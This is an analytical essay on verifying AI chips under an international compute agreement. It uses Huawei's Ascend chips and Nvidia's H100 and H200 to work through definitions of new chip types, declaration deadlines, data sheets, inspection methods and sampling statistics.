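Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, and the 910B followed. The 910C puts two dies of the 910B's design in one package with 128 gigabytes of memory. A rule on new chips could treat the 910C in two ways.

The 910C could be called a new chip, because Huawei sells it as one product and it is about twice as fast as a 910B. It could also be called two old chips in one package, because Huawei's software lists it as two devices with 64 gigabytes of memory each.

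The choice would not matter much under a cap on combined TPP. If each die keeps its old speed, 100,000 910Cs count for as much as 200,000 910Bs. It would matter under a cap on the number of packages or a duty to declare new chips. If the duty covered only new die designs, Huawei would not have to declare the 910C, even though its two dies can exchange data faster than two dies in separate packages.

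An agreement could treat the number of dies in a chip as START treated the number of stages in a missile, so that any change in the number would make the chip a new type. The 910C would then be a new type, and nobody would have to establish how closely its dies resembled the 910B's. Inspectors would still have to look inside the package to count the dies.

The next chip in the line, the 950, raises the opposite problem because its TPP is 8,000, about a third less than the 910C's. According to Xu, a system of 384 910Cs performs up to 300,000 trillion operations a second, or about 780 trillion per chip. At 16 bits, that makes a TPP of about 12,500.

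The size of the dies explains most of the difference. Epoch AI puts the 910C's two dies at about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's two at about 400, so the 950 has 40 per cent less silicon. Huawei probably made the dies smaller because it now depends more on a Chinese manufacturer with a less mature process, and a flaw is more likely to ruin a large die than a small one. The 950 adds 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that the 910C lacks, so it may still be the better chip for some work. A rule that treated a chip as new only if its TPP had risen would not count the 950 as new.

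### What laboratories found inside

A teardown laboratory buys a chip, removes the packaging, and photographs and measures the dies. Markings on a die can identify its designer or manufacturer. Under an electron microscope, the size and spacing of the transistors show which factory process produced them. The same methods can identify the maker of the memory.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis company, found that the die in an Ascend 910B was made by TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chip manufacturer. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The press traced the dies to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC had by then stopped supplying Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of silicon wafers this way in 2024.

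A year later TechInsights opened several samples of the 910C. Bloomberg reported that it again found dies from TSMC, along with older-generation memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC said it had made the dies before it cut off the supply.

These findings are strong evidence about the chips the laboratory opened, but weaker evidence about the rest. Suppose half of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies and half contain Chinese ones. If a laboratory opens five chips at random, the chance that all five contain TSMC dies is only 1 in 32, so it would probably discover the mixture. But a laboratory has to take whatever chips a dealer can get, and five chips from one dealer may well come from the same batch.

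Opening a chip usually destroys it, so a laboratory that wants to know its speed has to test it before opening it or buy another. Teardowns also cannot show how many chips Huawei has made.

### Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes

Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a US government estimate in June 2025. That September, Bloomberg reported on Huawei's production plans for 2026. Epoch AI has published estimates for both 2025 and 2026, and Tencent Technology relayed a count for 2025 by the market-research firm IDC.

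| Source | Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Chips Huawei could make |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Chips made |
| IDC | 2025 | 812,000 | Accelerator cards shipped in China |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies Huawei planned to make |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips made, most or all with two dies |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler's figure was for production capacity and probably left out chips that Huawei could assemble from foreign dies it had already stockpiled. In March 2025 CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies for Huawei. That is enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after losses in packaging. Kessler also had some reason to prefer a low figure, because he ran the agency whose controls were meant to keep Huawei's output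 low.

The two figures for 2026 are similar, but Bloomberg's is for dies and the other is for chips. The 910C and the 950 each contain two main dies, so 1.5 million such chips need about 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's figure. Bloomberg's report also came a year before the 950 chips were in wide use, and Huawei may have changed its plans since.

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the supply of memory, which it considers the main limit on Huawei's output:

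| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggling |

The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The figure for the 910C involves more guesswork. Epoch AI starts with the roughly 13 million stacks of foreign memory that reached China before American controls took effect, and assumes that 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used the stacks to make about 300,000 of the 910B, which takes four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C, which takes eight. If a fifth of the memory was lost in packaging, these chips used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 of the 910C at the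 same rate of loss.

A small error in the starting figures greatly changes the result of this calculation. If the original stockpile was 10 per cent smaller, the remainder would be enough for only 176,000 chips, 37 per cent fewer.

The figure for the other 150,000 910Cs depends on an estimate of how much memory was smuggled. Epoch AI looked at the revenue of two distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China, treated any unusual increase as smuggling, and used an assumed price to convert the money into an amount of memory. It calls the result highly speculative.

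The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. The match gives the estimate some support, but the reported figure is for expected shipments, not actual deliveries, and the estimate itself relies partly on Huawei's reported plans.

Huawei's own statements are of limited use for estimating how many chips it has shipped. In September 2026 it said that it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to more than 370 customers. It did not say how many chips a system contained or break down the shipments, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) pointed out. If each system contained 384 chips, the total would be at least 384,000.

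Such estimates are good enough to show that Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of its range. But the estimates would not be good enough for a treaty. If one had limited China to 500,000 new accelerators in 2025, Huawei would have been well under the limit by Kessler's figure and far over it by the other two.

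### Chips compared with missiles under observation

American analysts compared the SS-25 with the SS-13 without ever taking either missile apart. A laboratory with two Ascend chips can compare them directly, and it can keep old chips to compare with new ones when they appear.

Missiles were easier to count than chips are, because analysts had satellite photographs of silos and submarines. Outsiders can learn almost everything about a single sample of a chip and still be wrong about the total number by several hundred thousand. An agreement on chips would therefore need the other side's cooperation most in establishing how many there are.

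A laboratory also needs a sample of the chip. TechInsights obtained a 910C even though Huawei sold it mainly in China, but China could guard a later chip more closely, perhaps by installing it only in a few state-run data centres. For now, however, Huawei is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

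Since 30 November 2026 foreign customers have also been able to rent Ascend 950s over the internet, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A renter can time the chip's calculations without owning it. But Huawei controls the machine, so it could limit the speed or run the work on a different chip model, and the renter cannot see the dies. The renter's measurements are a little like telemetry, which observers also received only in the form the testing side chose to send.

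American rules initially hindered some of this work. In May 2025 BIS warned that using the 910B or 910C anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls. It made an exception for anyone who obtained a chip only to analyse it, including by destructive testing. A chip agreement could bar either government from blocking the purchase of samples, much as SALT banned interference with satellites.

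### Why Huawei and the Chinese government keep secrets

Huawei has a commercial reason to publish its chips' speeds, because it needs customers and programmers to commit to Ascend. Naming its suppliers would bring no such benefit and could do it a lot of harm. In a single week in January 2025, after the 910B teardown, the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, tightened the rules for contract manufacturers, and introduced the presumption that an advanced chip belongs in the upper tier of controls.

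Any supplier that outsiders identify can become the next target. A breakdown of production by memory type would show American officials which shortage hurt Huawei most and how long its stockpile would last. It could also expose the people and companies that had helped Huawei get restricted parts. Chinese manufacturers also have reason to worry, since they still buy some equipment and spare parts abroad.

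The Chinese government has its own reasons, though outsiders mostly have to infer them. It presents self-sufficiency in chips as a national goal, so proof that Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory was embarrassing. Uncertainty about Huawei's output may also help Beijing in bargaining. Some Americans argue that controls on Nvidia only hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and that argument is stronger if Huawei appears able to supply that market. But an impressive figure might lead Washington to tighten controls on Huawei's suppliers. Beijing can avoid choosing between these risks by not publishing a figure.

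China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Even if Huawei were willing to answer questions from BIS about its suppliers, it could hardly do so without asking Beijing first.

A treaty could therefore require some facts much more easily than others. Huawei already announces its chips' speed, memory and links, usually long before delivery. It would find the number of chips harder to disclose, and the origin of their parts hardest. START required a missile's owner to name the factory that made it, but the United States was not trying to cut off that factory's supplies, as it is with Huawei.

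An agreement could leave suppliers out of the declaration, since a cap on computing power does not depend on who made the chip. Inspectors would learn little about a chip's origin by timing it while it worked, but if they opened the package to count the dies, they could also find out who had made them.

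## A definition and a notification timetable for new accelerators

Several researchers have drawn up detailed plans for tracking AI chips under an international agreement. Their registers would show each government where the other side's accelerators are and who owns them. START also required each side to announce a new type of missile and give its measurements, but these plans draw much less on that part of the treaty.

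### What existing proposals would declare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven of the eight include a register of where chips are, and six would track chips through production. None of the categories covers announcing a new chip model. The paper notes that an agreement must specify which types of chip it tracks, but leaves that choice open.

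One of the eight is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each country 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100s. The register would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. Governments would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, and monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

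The draft's articles on chips do not define when two chips are the same type or require makers to state a new chip's speed and memory. This may be because the draft also restricts the design of "more performant or more efficient" AI chips, which would leave few new ones to declare. But that restriction needs a definition too. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has much more memory, and the draft does not settle whether Nvidia would have been allowed to design it.

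*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes that companies declare the large clusters they own and what they run on them. It treats a register of individual chips as optional. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford, describes a register of chip identifiers and owners. It also suggests checking at chip factories that hardware matches the expected designs, which assumes that someone has already filed a description to compare it with.

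Other proposals also concentrate on individual chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes logging each transfer of an advanced chip, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose registering chips' owners and locations. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* comes closest to a rule on new chip models. Makers would send an international body an identifier and other details for every chip they produced. Other governments could learn of a new model when its maker registered the first chip, but the proposal does not specify which details makers must send, and it does not require earlier notice.

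Some of this work draws directly on arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods names START as a possible model for sending inspectors to data centres to count chips.

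None of these proposals appears to contain a clause on new chip models, though an inspector who counts 50,000 identical packages also needs to know what one of them can do.

### Which characteristics to use

The rule below is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it, and its numbers are rough judgements that negotiators would want to change.

A maker can change some characteristics of an accelerator with a setting, and others only by designing a new die.

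| Characteristic | To lower it | To raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Easy: disable part of the die or slow its clock | Easy by a few per cent; beyond that, the chip needs a new die or more dies |
| Memory capacity | Easy: fit less memory | Moderate: fit larger memory stacks, if the die supports them |
| Memory bandwidth | Easy: slow the memory | Moderate: fit faster stacks, up to the limit of the die's connections |
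| Link bandwidth | Easy: disable some links | Hard: usually needs a new die |
| Number of dies | Moderate: needs a new package | Hard, unless the maker designed the dies to work together |
| Die area | Hard: needs a new die | Hard: needs a new die |
| Manufacturing process | Hard: needs a new die | Hard: needs a new die |

If calling a chip "new" only obliges its maker to declare it, without the advantages the label brought under START, the definition should also cover characteristics that are easy to change. Otherwise a maker could greatly improve a chip by fitting better memory and never have to report it.

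The illustrative rule includes every characteristic in the table except manufacturing process. Process names such as "5 nanometre" are closer to brand names than to measurements, so two factories can use the same name for different processes. Naming the process could also reveal the factory, which Huawei has strong reasons to hide. Die area provides much of the same information, because a design usually changes size when a maker moves it to a different process.

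### An illustrative definition

The rule covers any chip with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 1,600, or a memory bandwidth of at least 2,000 gigabytes a second. The second condition adds chips with slow arithmetic but fast memory.

A covered chip is a new type if it differs in at least one of these ways from every type that its maker has already declared:

| Characteristic | Difference that makes the chip new |
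|---|---|
| Number of dies that do arithmetic | Any change |
| Total area of those dies | 5 per cent or more |
| Arithmetic speed at 16, 8 or 4 bits | 10 per cent or more |
| Memory capacity | 10 per cent or more |
| Memory bandwidth | 10 per cent or more |
| Link bandwidth | 10 per cent or more |

Decreases count as well as increases. A chip that gains a precision its predecessor lacked is also new. All speeds are for dense arithmetic.

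A chip counts as a modification only if it stays within every limit when compared with a single declared type. The maker can't compare its memory with one old chip and its speed with another. The comparison uses the figures first declared for the old type, so successive small changes add up, as they did under SALT II.

The 10 per cent threshold leaves room for ordinary variation. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which they link to temperature. Makers also sell chips with slightly different numbers of working parts. If Nvidia sold the H100 with all 144 of its processor blocks working instead of 132, at the same clock speed, it would be 9 per cent faster and would still count as a modification. If Nvidia also raised the clock speed by 2 per cent, the chip would be 11 per cent faster and would count as new.

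The rule also covers powerful graphics cards for video games, which American regulations treat more leniently. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* gives a good reason to start with a broad scope: it is easy to remove a chip from a register later, but it would be hard to trace chips that had been left out. Declaring a model is also much less work than tracking individual cards, since one data sheet covers every card of that model.

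### The rule applied to real chips

The table applies the rule to three pairs of chips, using published specifications and, for Huawei's die areas, outside estimates. The third pair dates from 2026.

| | H100 to H200 | 910B to 910C | 950PR to 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dies | 1 in both | 1 to 2 | 2 in both |
| Total die area | No change | About +100% | No change |
| TPP | No change | About +100% | No change |
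| Memory capacity | 80 to 141 GB (+76%) | 64 to 128 GB (+100%) | 128 to 144 GB (+13%) |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 to 4,800 GB/s (+43%) | About +100% | 1,600 to 4,000 GB/s (+150%) |
| Rule based only on arithmetic speed | Not new | New | Not new |
| Illustrative rule | New | New | New |

A rule based only on arithmetic speed would not distinguish the H200 from the H100, because the two chips are equally fast at every precision. But the H200 has more memory. A model with 60 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 120 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one H200 but needs two H100s. The H200's higher memory bandwidth also lets it run a model up to 43 per cent faster when bandwidth is the bottleneck.

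The same rule would miss Huawei's 950DT, as well as Nvidia's A800 and H800 with their slower links.

The second die alone makes the 910C a new accelerator. An arithmetic rule would classify it as new only if the rule measured whole packages instead of single dies.

A new type must differ from all its maker's declared types, so the 950DT must also differ from the two older Huawei chips. It has one more die than the 910B and about 40 per cent less die area than the 910C, which makes it a new type. The 950PR is new for the same reasons.

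### Whether a maker gains from the label

Under a cap that assigns each type a fixed number of units, a maker would want a faster chip to count as an existing type and a slowed-down chip, such as the H20, to count as a new type.

An agreement can remove most of this incentive by making the count depend on a chip's specifications instead of its label. A modified chip that is 9 per cent faster would then count for 9 per cent more, so its maker would gain nothing by calling it an old type. A chip with disabled parts would get the lower count only if its owner could not restore them.

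The count can also include memory. Scher and colleagues define a cluster as large when either its combined speed or its combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Nine H200s have 1,269 gigabytes and ten have 1,410, so an owner could keep only nine H200s outside the monitoring system, compared with 16 H100s. Under the draft, this lower limit applies without classifying the H200 as new, but inspectors would still need a reliable figure for its memory.

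Early disclosure can hurt a chip's maker even if the label does not affect the count. Rivals could learn the chip's specifications months before its launch, and customers who heard about it might put off buying the current model. The governments could keep the data confidential until the maker announced the chip or the first data centre installed it. Modifications would need a short report too, so a maker would save little effort by avoiding the "new" label.

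Makers would also benefit from declaring a chip if members of the agreement let their companies buy only declared types, because a maker would then need to file a data sheet to reach foreign customers. This rule would have less effect on chips that a government built only for its own use, which are the ones other governments would most want to know about.

### Four stages and their deadlines

START tied its deadlines to events in a missile's life, and a chip goes through similar stages. The maker sends the final design to a factory, which uses it to produce the first samples. Engineers test these, often find faults and may have to change the design. Once the samples work well enough, the factory begins volume production, and customers install the chips in data centres.

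| Stage | Nearest START event | Deadline | What the maker's government provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final design goes to the factory | None | Within 14 days | Code name, number of dies, expected date of samples |
| First packaged samples leave the plant | First prototype leaves the factory | Within 14 days | Provisional data sheet |
| Volume production begins | Formal declaration | Within 14 days, or at least 45 days before the first installation, whichever comes first | Full data sheet and samples for testing |
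| First installation in a data centre | First deployment | Within 14 days | Date of installation |

The provisional data sheet comes shortly after the first samples, rather than before them as under START, because a maker doesn't know how fast a chip will run until it has tested one. Specifications can also change a lot at this stage, as the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin did.

Suppose a maker sends a design to the factory on 1 March 2027. Its government must give notice by 15 March. The first samples leave the plant on 20 July, so the provisional data sheet is due by 3 August. Volume production begins on 1 December, which would make the full data sheet due by 15 December. However, it is due by 6 December because that is 45 days before a customer plans to install the first chips, on 20 January 2028.

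A chip that combines an old die with new memory, such as the H200, would skip the first stage because the factory already has the design. If a customer had installed an H200 on 1 April 2024, at the start of the planned delivery period, the full data sheet would have been due by 16 February. That was about three months after Nvidia announced the chip, so the company could have met the deadline with little difficulty.

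Makers often send early samples to important customers, and a rule that exempted samples without limit would let a customer fill a data centre with them. The chip rule could limit samples, as START limited prototypes. For example, a maker could be allowed to place at most 1,000 with customers before filing the full data sheet. If the chip were as fast as Nvidia's B200, 1,000 samples could still do as much arithmetic as about 2,300 H100s.

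If inspectors found an undeclared type of chip in a data centre, the owner would have to switch the chips off until 45 days after the maker's government filed the full data sheet. A maker that declared late would therefore delay its own customers. The other government could not extend the 45 days merely by objecting, so it could not use the rule to block a chip.

Outsiders could not check the date on which a maker sends a design file to a factory, but inspectors at the factories and packaging plants could observe the next two stages. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring of this kind, starting with the production of the memory and the dies. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the most advanced chips and memory, but China is building a separate supply chain that inspectors could enter only with the Chinese government's consent. Without access to factories,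 inspectors would have to trust the maker's earlier notices. They could check only the date of first installation, and only in data centres they knew about.

### A draft data sheet

The example uses Nvidia's figures for the H200.

| Entry | H200 |
|---|---|
| Maker and model | Nvidia H200 |
| Closest declared type | H100 |
| Differences that make it new | Memory capacity +76%; memory bandwidth +43% |
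| Dies that do arithmetic, and total area | 1 die, 814 mm² |
| Processor blocks on the die, and number active | 144, of which 132 active |
| Whether the owner can restore disabled blocks | Nvidia to state |
| Steps per block in each clock cycle, at 8 bits | 4,096 |
| Clock speed at the declared peak | 1.83 billion cycles a second |
| Dense speed, in trillions of operations a second | 989 at 16 bits; 1,979 at 8 bits; no 4-bit arithmetic |
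| TPP | 15,832 |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | 141 GB; 4,800 GB/s |
| Link bandwidth, both directions combined | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 watts |
| Results on the agreed test programs | Speed reached and software version |

Some entries let the other side check the declared speed by calculation. In each clock cycle, a block of processors can perform a fixed number of multiply-and-add steps. The number of steps the whole chip can perform in a second is therefore

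active blocks × steps per block per cycle × cycles per second.

For the H200 this is 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or about 989 trillion steps a second. At 8 bits the TPP is 2 × 989.4 × 8, or about 15,831, which matches the declared figure apart from rounding. A maker that understated the speed would also have to falsify at least one of these entries, giving inspectors more chances to find an error.

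The agreement would also need a rule on rounding. Scher and colleagues give the H100 a TPP of 15,824, based on its rounded 16-bit speed, and set the limit for an unmonitored cluster at 16 times that, or 253,184. The H100's published 8-bit speed gives a TPP of 15,832. At that figure, 16 H100s have a combined TPP of 253,312 and exceed the limit, although Scher and colleagues meant it to allow exactly 16.

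The data sheet leaves out suppliers, customers and design files. Harack and colleagues point out that advanced chips are hard to verify partly because their design and manufacture involve company and state secrets, so the sheet focuses on facts a laboratory could check on a sample. It also leaves out how many chips the maker has produced, because that number changes every day and belongs in a separate register.

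### Yearly releases leave little time

Because chip makers release new models so often, a slow declaration procedure might still be dealing with one chip when its successor arrived.

The paperwork need not take long. START allowed only 30 days between the formal declaration and the first deployment, and the chip rule allows 45. If ten makers each released three new types a year, their governments would file 30 data sheets a year, or about one every 12 days. A small technical staff could probably handle that, especially since makers already prepare most of the figures for their customers.

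Disagreements would be harder to fit into a yearly cycle. The argument over the SS-25 lasted more than three years, and in that time a company that released a new chip every year could replace a disputed chip three times. A chip agreement would therefore need a provisional figure that applied as soon as a dispute began. New types would also have to enter the list automatically, without an amendment for each one.

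The definition would age slowly because most of its thresholds are percentages. A 10 per cent rise in memory bandwidth is 335 gigabytes a second for the H100 and 2,200 for Rubin. The fixed minimums for coverage would age faster. As ordinary computers improved, more of them would pass a TPP of 1,600, and the two sides would have to raise that figure or accept more data sheets. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body propose changes to definitions, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Its director could make some urgent changes that took effect at once and lasted 30 days. That is much faster than amending a treaty, but a government might hesitate to let an official change the limits on its companies so quickly, even temporarily.

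### Software can make a declared chip faster

A missile's throw-weight depends mostly on its hardware, but an accelerator's useful speed also depends on software, which its maker can improve long after filing a data sheet. For example, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly got less performance from Huawei's 910C than its peak speed would suggest. If better software closed that gap, every 910C already in use would become about a third faster.

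The declared peak already allows for improvements in software. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly use about 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical peak when they train a model. If new software raises that to 60 per cent, the chip does 20 per cent more useful work, but its peak stays the same. A cap based on peak speed therefore counts these gains against the owner before they happen. It also overcounts chips with poor software, which the owners of Huawei chips might consider unfair.

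Some updates do change the peak, for example by raising the clock speed or switching on parts of the die that the maker had disabled. Under the illustrative rule, an update that raised a declared figure by 10 per cent or more would make the chip a new type. The maker's government would have to file a new data sheet at least 45 days before the update's release, and the higher figure would then apply to every installed chip that could run the update. Smaller increases would also raise the count but would need only a short report.

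Better training methods are a larger problem, because they reduce the arithmetic needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. If that continued for three years, 100,000 chips could train a model that would have taken 2.7 million at the start. The data sheets would still be accurate, but a cap set in the first year would permit far more capable models than its negotiators had intended. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restrict research into better training methods as well.

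## Exhibiting a chip, protecting trade secrets and settling disputes

START's inspectors could confirm a missile's size with a tape measure, but measuring an AI chip's dimensions would be nearly useless, because a fast chip and a slow one can be the same size. Inspectors would have to run the chip, look inside it, or both. They would mostly be checking whether the maker had understated the chip's speed, since a cap on computing power gives makers no reason to exaggerate it.

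The table lists the options from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the package and checking its serial number | Which registered chip this is | Perhaps how many the maker has produced |
| Timed test programs | A minimum speed | Little that a buyer could not measure |
| Measuring memory and power | A minimum memory size; whether the chip is working hard | Little during a test, more if the chip is doing a customer's work |
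| X-ray imaging | Number and size of the dies; number of memory stacks | How the maker assembles the package |
| Cutting the chip open | Exact die area, processor blocks and, layer by layer, the circuits | The factory, the process and possibly the whole design |

### Serial numbers

Anyone can print a false number on a package, so an electronic identity is better. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia builds a secret key into its chips and issues certificates for them. An inspector can check the certificates to confirm that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product. But Nvidia controls the certificates, so Chinese inspectors would be relying on the company they were inspecting. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is also unclear how well the H100 protects its key. Someone who extracted the key could make another chip pass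 as the original.

Serial numbers can also reveal how many chips a company has made. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a company numbers its chips consecutively and the highest number in a random sample of 59 is 480,000, it has probably made about 488,000. Huawei guards its production total closely, but it could prevent such estimates by giving its chips random serial numbers.

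### Timed tests

Unlike a missile's size, a chip's speed can be reduced for an exhibition, so a timed test proves only that the chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test.

Even in an honest test, a chip runs below its peak speed. *Ascend to Science* (2026) measured Huawei's 910C at about 324 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 85.5 per cent of its peak. (The figure is probably for one of the chip's two dies, since it implies a peak of only about 379 trillion.) The 14.5 per cent shortfall exceeds the 10 per cent difference in speed that would make a chip new under the illustrative definition.

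Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with one whose performance inspectors already know. If the same program reaches 85 per cent of the peak on both, the shortfall cancels out, but the share may differ between chips. *Ascend to Science* measured only 259 trillion operations a second on the older 910B. Huawei has never published that chip's specifications, but *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) estimates its peak at 353 to 399 trillion, so the test reached 65 to 73 per cent of it. The software may have suited the newer chip better, or the tested 910B may have been one of the slower versions.

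Tests at an exhibition would also need to keep the chip revision, driver software, and power and clock settings the same. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) held these constant across its tests, except when it was studying their effects.

A maker that wanted to cheat could write software that detects the test and lowers the clock speed, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. Inspectors could vary their programs to make this harder. They could also measure the clock speed independently, using the electromagnetic method Baker and colleagues suggest, and compare it with the speed of the same chip model running in a data centre.

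A maker could also hide a chip's speed by disabling parts of it. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) describe a program that measures how long each block of processors takes to fetch data from different parts of the memory. It found 132 active blocks in Nvidia's H200 and 148 in the B200, without Nvidia's help. Inspectors could compare such a count with the data sheet, but the count would not include any block that the maker had switched off for the test.

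The program could not have counted the dies from the delays alone. In the B200, which has two dies, the blocks fell into two equal groups, and fetching data from one group to the other took 30 extra clock cycles. The H200 has only one die, but its blocks also fell into two equal groups, with a delay of 31 cycles.

### Memory and power

Inspectors can check a chip's memory by filling it with random data and asking for the data back. A chip with 64 gigabytes cannot return 128 gigabytes of random data, because random data cannot be compressed. But a chip with 128 gigabytes can be made to look as if it has only 64, so this test also gives only a minimum for the chip's capacity.

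Power is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip's speed cannot easily be worked out from the electricity it uses, since chips run at below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their peak, depending on the job. Power is more useful as a check on the timed test. If a chip with a declared maximum of 700 watts draws only 400 during a test of its top speed, it is probably running below that speed. A determined maker could disguise this by having the chip do useless arithmetic to draw more power.

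### X-rays and cutting

Commercial X-ray tools can typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That is far too coarse to show transistors but more than fine enough to measure dies. The H200's die covers 814 square millimetres. If it were square, a 5 per cent increase in area would lengthen each side by about 0.7 millimetres, which is 700 times the coarser limit.

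An X-ray image would also show how many dies and memory stacks a package contains. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the dual-die Ascend 910 has eight stacks. If Huawei declared that this package held only half as much memory as usual, inspectors would know to ask why.

Finer images are possible, but only of tiny areas. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres on a piece of chip less than 5 micrometres across. Covering the H200's die would take more than 30 million such pieces. The institute has also imaged a flat chip at 18.9 nanometres without cutting out a tiny piece. An agreement could limit image resolution so that inspectors could count and measure the dies without seeing the circuits.

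X-rays do not show whether a piece of silicon works. Makers sometimes put blank silicon in a package to keep it rigid, and a dishonest maker could describe a working die as a blank. Inspectors who doubted that description would have to open the package.

Opening the chip lets inspectors do what commercial teardown laboratories do, and also count the processor blocks on the die. They could then remove the layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues say this would let the inspectors calculate how many operations the circuits can perform per clock cycle. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, but several laboratories could save time by grinding copies of the chip down to different depths.

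Cutting a chip open would be the hardest method for a maker to fool. But it would destroy the chip and expose most of its secrets, and the result would apply only to the chips that inspectors cut. An agreement could reserve cutting for disputes and normally go no further than a photograph of the die. Even a photograph might reveal too much for Huawei, because it could identify the factory that made the chip.

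### How many chips to test

A maker could prepare a special chip for the exhibition, or pick the slowest from a batch. Inspectors should therefore choose the samples themselves from ordinary stock, as American laboratories already do under the H200 rule. They would also need to check that the chips in data centres matched the model they had examined.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes physically checking a random sample of registered chips. If a fraction *p* of a large stock is misdeclared, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is

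1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 5 per cent misdeclared, inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance need 0.95^*n* to be no more than 0.05. This gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

so they must test 59 chips.

| Share misdeclared | Chips to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of chips inspectors need to examine barely grows with the size of the stock. They need 57 for a stock of 1,000 and 59 for a stock of 100,000 or 10 million. Cutting open 59 chips worth $30,000 each would destroy about $1.8 million of equipment, a small fraction of the $3 billion that 100,000 chips would cost.

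The calculation assumes that the test always recognises a misdeclared chip. If it recognises only four out of five, the required sample rises from 59 chips to 74. If the test misses every chip that the manufacturer has slowed down, no sample is large enough to detect those chips.

A clean result does not rule out a smaller fraud. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips (1 per cent) were misdeclared, a random sample of 59 would have only a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A second random sample of the same size would raise the combined chance to 69 per cent, so regular inspections would make even a small fraud risky.

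Inspectors would draw serial numbers at random and require the host to produce those chips before it had time to swap them. They might do some of this remotely. Alpay and Alpay timed internet signals to place a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. A chip's owner can delay its replies but can't make a signal travel faster than light. The owner could still have a nearby computer reply for a distant chip, so Alpay and Alpay also use the chip's pattern of memory delays as a fingerprint.

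### Private companies and their secrets

Foreign inspectors have visited private companies before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah owned by the Hercules company (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026). But unlike Nvidia and Huawei, Hercules and the Soviet factories did not compete for customers.

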